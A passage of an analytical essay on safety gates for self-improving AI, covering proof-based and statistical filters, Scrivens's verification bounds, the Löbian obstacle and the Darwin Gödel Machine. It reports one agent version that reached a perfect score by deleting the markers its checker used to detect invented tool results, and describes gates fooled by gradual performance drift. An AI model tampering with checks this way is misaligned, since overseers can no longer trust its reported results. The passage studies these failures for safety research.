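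Finally, some harmless programs have no proof in the filter's system, such as the one that searches for its own certificate. Blanchard and colleagues describe another, a 748-state Turing machine that looks for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, so HaltHarm is harmless on it. But Gödel's theorem implies that ZF then cannot prove its own consistency, so a filter that reasons within ZF will refuse the program however much computing power it has. Its operators can get the program admitted by adding the consistency of ZF as an axiom, but they have to decide whether they trust that axiom.

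## Filters on self-improving systems

When a filter refuses a single program, the program's author can often submit another that does the same work. A self-improving system proposes a long series of changes to its own code or parameters, and each builds on those already accepted, so refusing one change holds back all that would have followed. If each change makes the system 1 per cent more productive, 1,000 changes make it about 21,000 times as productive as at the start. If the filter refuses half of them, the system becomes only about 145 times as productive.

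A refusal has a safe default here, because the current version, which the filter has already approved, keeps running. Wrong acceptances are more serious than before. If a filter lets through one in every 1,000 harmful changes, the chance that it stops all of the first 1,000 is about 37 per cent, and a single harmful change could disable the filter. A sound filter never accepts a harmful change, so the main question is how much improvement it allows.

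### Two conditions on a gate

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, sets two conditions for a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed change. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth change if that change is unsafe, and τₙ the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. The conditions are:

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + ... is finite

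τ₁ + τ₂ + τ₃ + ... is infinite

The first condition gives the gate some chance of never accepting an unsafe change. For example, if δₙ is 1/(n + 1)² and the errors are independent, this chance is one half even when every proposed change is unsafe. The second condition rules out a gate that eventually stops accepting anything.

A statistical classifier judges a change by some measured features, such as the average size of the parameters. Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that no set of feature values occurs only among safe ones. For any α above 1, the two probabilities then satisfy

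τₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β, where β = (α − 1)/α and C = exp(β · D).

D is the Rényi divergence of order α, which measures how far the features of safe changes differ from those of unsafe ones. The inequality holds because a classifier that rarely accepts unsafe changes can accept only a small region of feature values, and if D is finite, that region cannot contain many safe changes either.

Suppose the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. With α = 3, β is 2/3 and C is about 2.72. If the gate keeps δₙ below 1/n², then τₙ is at most 2.72/n^(4/3). These bounds add up to less than 10, so the system accepts, on average, fewer than ten safe changes in an endless run. A gate that accepts half of the safe changes at every step must also accept at least 16 per cent of the unsafe ones, so its total risk grows without limit.

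The theorem covers risks that shrink at least as fast as c/n^p for some p above 1, provided that D is finite for some α above p/(p − 1). It does not cover every sequence of risks with a finite sum. If δₙ is 1/(n ln² n), the sum is finite, but Scrivens concedes that the best classifier may meet both conditions. The general claim that classifiers cannot meet both conditions is therefore false without the restriction on how fast the risks shrink.

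Scrivens also gives a bound for a fixed number of steps, which holds however the risk is divided among them. Over N steps with a total risk of B, a classifier does best by taking a risk of B/N at each step. With a million steps, a total risk of 1 and the same two bell curves, it accepts at most about 87 safe changes out of a million. A proof-based verifier, assumed to accept half of them, accepts about 500,000.

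The figure of 87 depends heavily on how well the features separate the two groups. By the same formula, the limit is about 3,000 if the centres are two standard deviations apart, and about 226,000 if they are four apart. A total risk of 1 is also quite generous, because if all million changes were unsafe, the gate would have a 63 per cent chance of accepting at least one.

### How the verifier avoids the bound

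Scrivens's verifier starts from a version of the system that is known to be safe in a fixed list of situations. In one test, a neural network with 240 parameters steers a simulated robot around obstacles. Let m be the robot's smallest distance from any obstacle, and L an upper limit on how far its path can shift per unit of change in the parameters. If the new parameters are within r = m/L of the old ones, the path shifts by less than m, so the robot cannot hit an obstacle. With m = 0.326 and L = 44.57, r is about 0.0073. The verifier accepts every change smaller than r and rejects the rest.

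Scrivens concludes that safety gates should use verification instead of classification. But the ball check also sorts changes into two classes, and a classifier could apply it if it had the distance from the known safe version as a feature. The inequality does not apply to the check because its assumption of overlap fails. Every setting of the 240 parameters is either safe or unsafe, and nothing inside the ball is unsafe. The check's advantage therefore comes from knowing mathematically that a whole region is safe. This fits Ray's finding that combining fallible judges does not improve the trade-off unless it adds information.

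Trained classifiers performed badly in the companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026). Over 500 steps, one that was not retrained accepted 42 per cent of safe changes and 37 per cent of unsafe ones. Another, which Scrivens retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. Some classifiers took all 240 parameters as input, so the overlap theorem does not explain their failure. They probably failed because a thousand examples or fewer are not enough to learn such a complicated boundary.

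The comparison of 87 with 500,000 also does not account for the size of the changes. The verifier accepts half of the changes when a typical change to each parameter is 0.00033. Scrivens puts its acceptance rate below one in a million when a typical change is 0.01, the size used in the main classifier tests.

### The test on GPT-2

Scrivens also tried the verifier on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The changes affected only an added component with 147,456 parameters. A changed model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice the original value of 16.3.

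All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe. Of the 100 outside it, 92 were safe and 8 were unsafe. The verifier accepted 50 of the 142 safe changes, or 35.2 per cent, and none of the unsafe ones. This percentage is a poor measure of the verifier because it depends on how many changes the experimenter tried on each side of the boundary. With 500 safe changes inside the ball instead of 50, it would have been 84 per cent.

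Scrivens notes that the verifier makes no false acceptances only if L is a true upper limit. Here L was an estimate, five times the value suggested by probes in 100 random directions. Fifty successful tests are weak evidence that this estimate is high enough, especially if someone could search for a direction in which perplexity rises much faster.

The estimate of L is doubtful for another reason. The formula m/L gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the length of the original parameter vector. The eight unsafe changes were more than 1.5 times the capped radius from the original vector. If any of them were within 97 of it, the estimate of L was too low.

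For networks of up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens derived L mathematically, which removes the condition but shrinks the ball. In the largest of these networks, the derived L was about 770 times the estimated one, so the largest change the verifier could accept was about 770 times smaller.

Low perplexity is also a poor specification of harmlessness, since a model can predict text well and still give dangerous advice. Inside the ball, perplexity never rose by more than about 0.05, so the changes the verifier accepted barely affected what it measured.

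### Whether small safe changes add up

A gate can accept infinitely many changes without allowing any improvement. The system could move back and forth inside one ball forever, and the second condition would still hold. When Scrivens instead chose changes that improved the robot's performance, the gain was 2.95 per cent, and by then the system had used 95 per cent of the ball's radius.

To go further, the system must move to the best version found so far, have someone check its safety again, and start a new ball there. Scrivens did this ten times in each of three simulated tasks. The margins in the table come from single runs, and the gains are averages over five runs.

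| Task | Improvement | Margin in first ball | Margin in last ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a robot around obstacles | 10.4 per cent | 0.357 | 0.050 |
| Moving a robot arm | 4.31 points of reward | 2.88 | 5.61 |
| Moving the arm around obstacles | 3.21 points of reward | 0.046 | 0.001 |

Small changes can therefore add up, and the system with the unobstructed arm became safer as it improved. But where better performance means passing closer to an obstacle, each new ball tends to be smaller than the last. In the third task, the radius fell from 0.084 to 0.005, and progress had almost stopped by the sixth ball. One of the five runs also accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks. This could not have happened with a correct margin and a valid L, so at least one of the estimates was wrong.

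Scrivens's largest test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The gate accepted 79 per cent of 200 training steps without testing the model, and the training loss fell from 9.64 to 1.75, so the accepted steps helped train the model. However, the safety check at the start of each new ball consisted of ten adversarial prompts. When Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 checks and did not pass at the end. The ball reduced the number of tests in these experiments, but the claim of safety still depended on them.

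### The Löbian obstacle

A gate that accepts only parameters close to the current ones cannot approve a thorough redesign, but a conservative filter could if the redesigned system came with a proof that it was harmless. However, in 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty with such proofs, which they called the Löbian obstacle, that arises when the successor will also decide what to do by proving things.

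Suppose system A performs an act only if it can prove, in a formal theory T, that the act is safe. A is considering whether to build B, which would use the same theory and follow the same rule. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains trust in this setting as the ability to prove formally that the conclusions of later agents will be true. A might try to reason as follows:

1. B will perform an act only if T proves that the act is safe.
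2. If T proves that an act is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore everything B does will be safe.

A cannot take the second step. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true" for some sentence S, then T also proves S. If T could prove the second step for every act, it would prove every act safe, including the harmful ones. So if T is sound, A cannot approve B by this argument, although anyone who trusts A's reasoning has the same grounds for trusting B's.

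A can still check any proof that B has already written out, but it has difficulty approving all of B's future proofs at once, before anyone has seen them. A system that could foresee everything its successor would do might have little reason to build it.

The importance of this obstacle depends on how often a self-improving system needs general trust in its successor's reasoning. It doesn't need that trust for changes that are easy to verify, such as replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one that gives the same results. The obstacle does affect changes to the part of the system that decides which acts are safe. It may also affect long series of redesigns, where nobody at the start can analyse the later versions in detail and the only available argument is that each version will choose its successor carefully.

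### Proposed repairs

The simplest repair is to make the successor logically weaker. If T includes an axiom that a weaker theory is sound, A can approve a B that reasons in that theory, just as a sound filter can assume that an earlier filter is sound. But B's own successor must then be weaker still. A system that starts with 100 such axioms, each stating that the next weaker theory is sound, can approve a line of only 100 successors this way. The successors may become faster and better informed, but each can prove less than the one before.

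Another repair keeps the proof checker fixed. A commenter on So8res's *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* (2013) suggested that A should prove only that B will never act without a proof in T and will never build a successor without the same restriction. This is a claim about how B's program works, so A can prove it without assuming that T is sound. People who trust T can then conclude for themselves that B is safe. The commenter acknowledged that no later version could improve its basic logic. An external filter works in much the same way if the system cannot alter it.

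This approach also limits what follows from Gumbau Mezquita's theorem that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive a system's next self-modification. Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep its certificate. But if an insulin pump can rewrite its forecasting program and cannot alter the final step that limits the dose, one proof about that step covers every version of the pump, even if its behaviour never stops changing.

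A more technical repair, parametric polymorphism, gives T an unspecified number κ. If T proves a statement about κ, the system may infer the same statement about κ − 1. This inference is slightly weaker than the one Löb's theorem rules out. Let the statement be "this act leads to no harm within κ steps". B proves it for each of its acts, so A may conclude that B will do no harm for κ − 1 steps after taking over. If A's own first step is also harmless, there are κ harmless steps in all, and A can approve B by the standard it applies to its other acts. The argument works for every value of κ, so successors do not have to become weaker. The method suits prohibitions, which can be checked one step at a time, but a duty to do something eventually cannot be divided this way.

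Other researchers have moved away from requiring certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski sketches results for agents that choose the act with the highest expected utility, and asks which of their properties persist through self-modification. This approach fits real systems better, since few of them can prove what their acts will lead to. Demski also widens the problem beyond self-modification, so that a system must have no motive to remove its safeguards either by rewriting itself or by manipulating the people who maintain it.

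### From proofs of benefit to tests

So far the filter has checked changes only for safety, but a self-improving system also has to decide whether a change is worth making. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which requires a proof for this decision too. While the machine works on its ordinary task, part of it searches for proofs about its own program. It may rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility.

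Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that such a machine must miss infinitely many real improvements. To prove that a new program is better than the present one, it may have to prove that the present one fails. If the present program fails by running forever, there may be no proof that it does. The machine therefore makes false refusals for the same reason a conservative filter does.

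In practice, the lack of formal models is a bigger problem than undecidability. Suppose a programming assistant could give itself a better tool for editing files. The benefit depends on how a language model will use the tool and what tasks people will set, and nobody has an accurate formal model of either. Jenny Zhang and colleagues said they abandoned proof in the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) because most changes are hard to prove beneficial.

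The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own code and tests each new version on programming problems. The underlying language model stays the same. The system keeps an archive of working versions, including some that score poorly, because a weak version may lead to a better one later. It raised its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, from 20 to 50 per cent. The original Gödel machine, given the same agent, would probably have made none of these changes, because it would have had no proof that they would help.

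The tests were also open to cheating. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce how often the agent invented results from tools it had not used. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checker used to detect invented results.

A self-improving system can use tests to judge whether a change is useful and a conservative filter to judge whether it is harmful. Tests may be good enough for judging usefulness because the system can usually reverse a change that turns out to be useless. The Darwin Gödel Machine had no conservative filter and relied on a sandbox, time limits and human supervision.

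### The limits of testing each update

Moser and colleagues study gates that must always reach a decision on whether a new program is better than the current one. They prove that no such gate can accept every improvement and nothing else. Their counterexample is a contrary program like those used to prove that total deciders for harm are impossible.

Moser and colleagues also prove that no self-improving system can be guaranteed to find an improvement whenever there is one, even if it can read the code of the program generating the proposals. This task might seem easier than judging every proposal, since the system has to find only one improvement. Suppose the present program prints 0 and a better one would print 1. The generator proposes a single new program, q, along with endless copies of the present one. The new program prints 0 if the system selects it, and 1 if the system selects anything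 else or nothing. The system therefore either selects a program that is no better or misses the only improvement.

Time limits remove this problem. Suppose a gate scores each program by what it does within T steps and checks only a fixed number of proposals. It can run each one for T steps and find any that improves the score. The program q no longer causes the problem, because it would have to finish the whole search within T steps, and the search takes longer than that.

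Self-improving systems add a new difficulty, because their score on a time-limited test can keep rising while their real performance falls. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which each version quickly solves one task that the previous version solved slowly, but no longer solves another. The table shows their construction for six tasks, with a test that ends before any slow solution finishes.

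| Version | Tasks solved quickly | Tasks solved slowly | Test score | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| First update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Second update | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third update | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts every update, even though each one makes the system worse. No program in the series tries to deceive the gate or refers to itself. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the decline in performance. They leave open how fast performance could fall if the system adapted to the schedule of these longer tests.

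A conservative filter for harm avoids this drift because it checks every version against the same specification, not against the previous version. If the proof for each version covers everything that version does, no series of approved updates can lead to a forbidden act. The filter does not protect against a gradual loss of usefulness or against harms the specification omits. If later versions become better at finding these omissions, a specification that was adequate for the first version may be inadequate for them.
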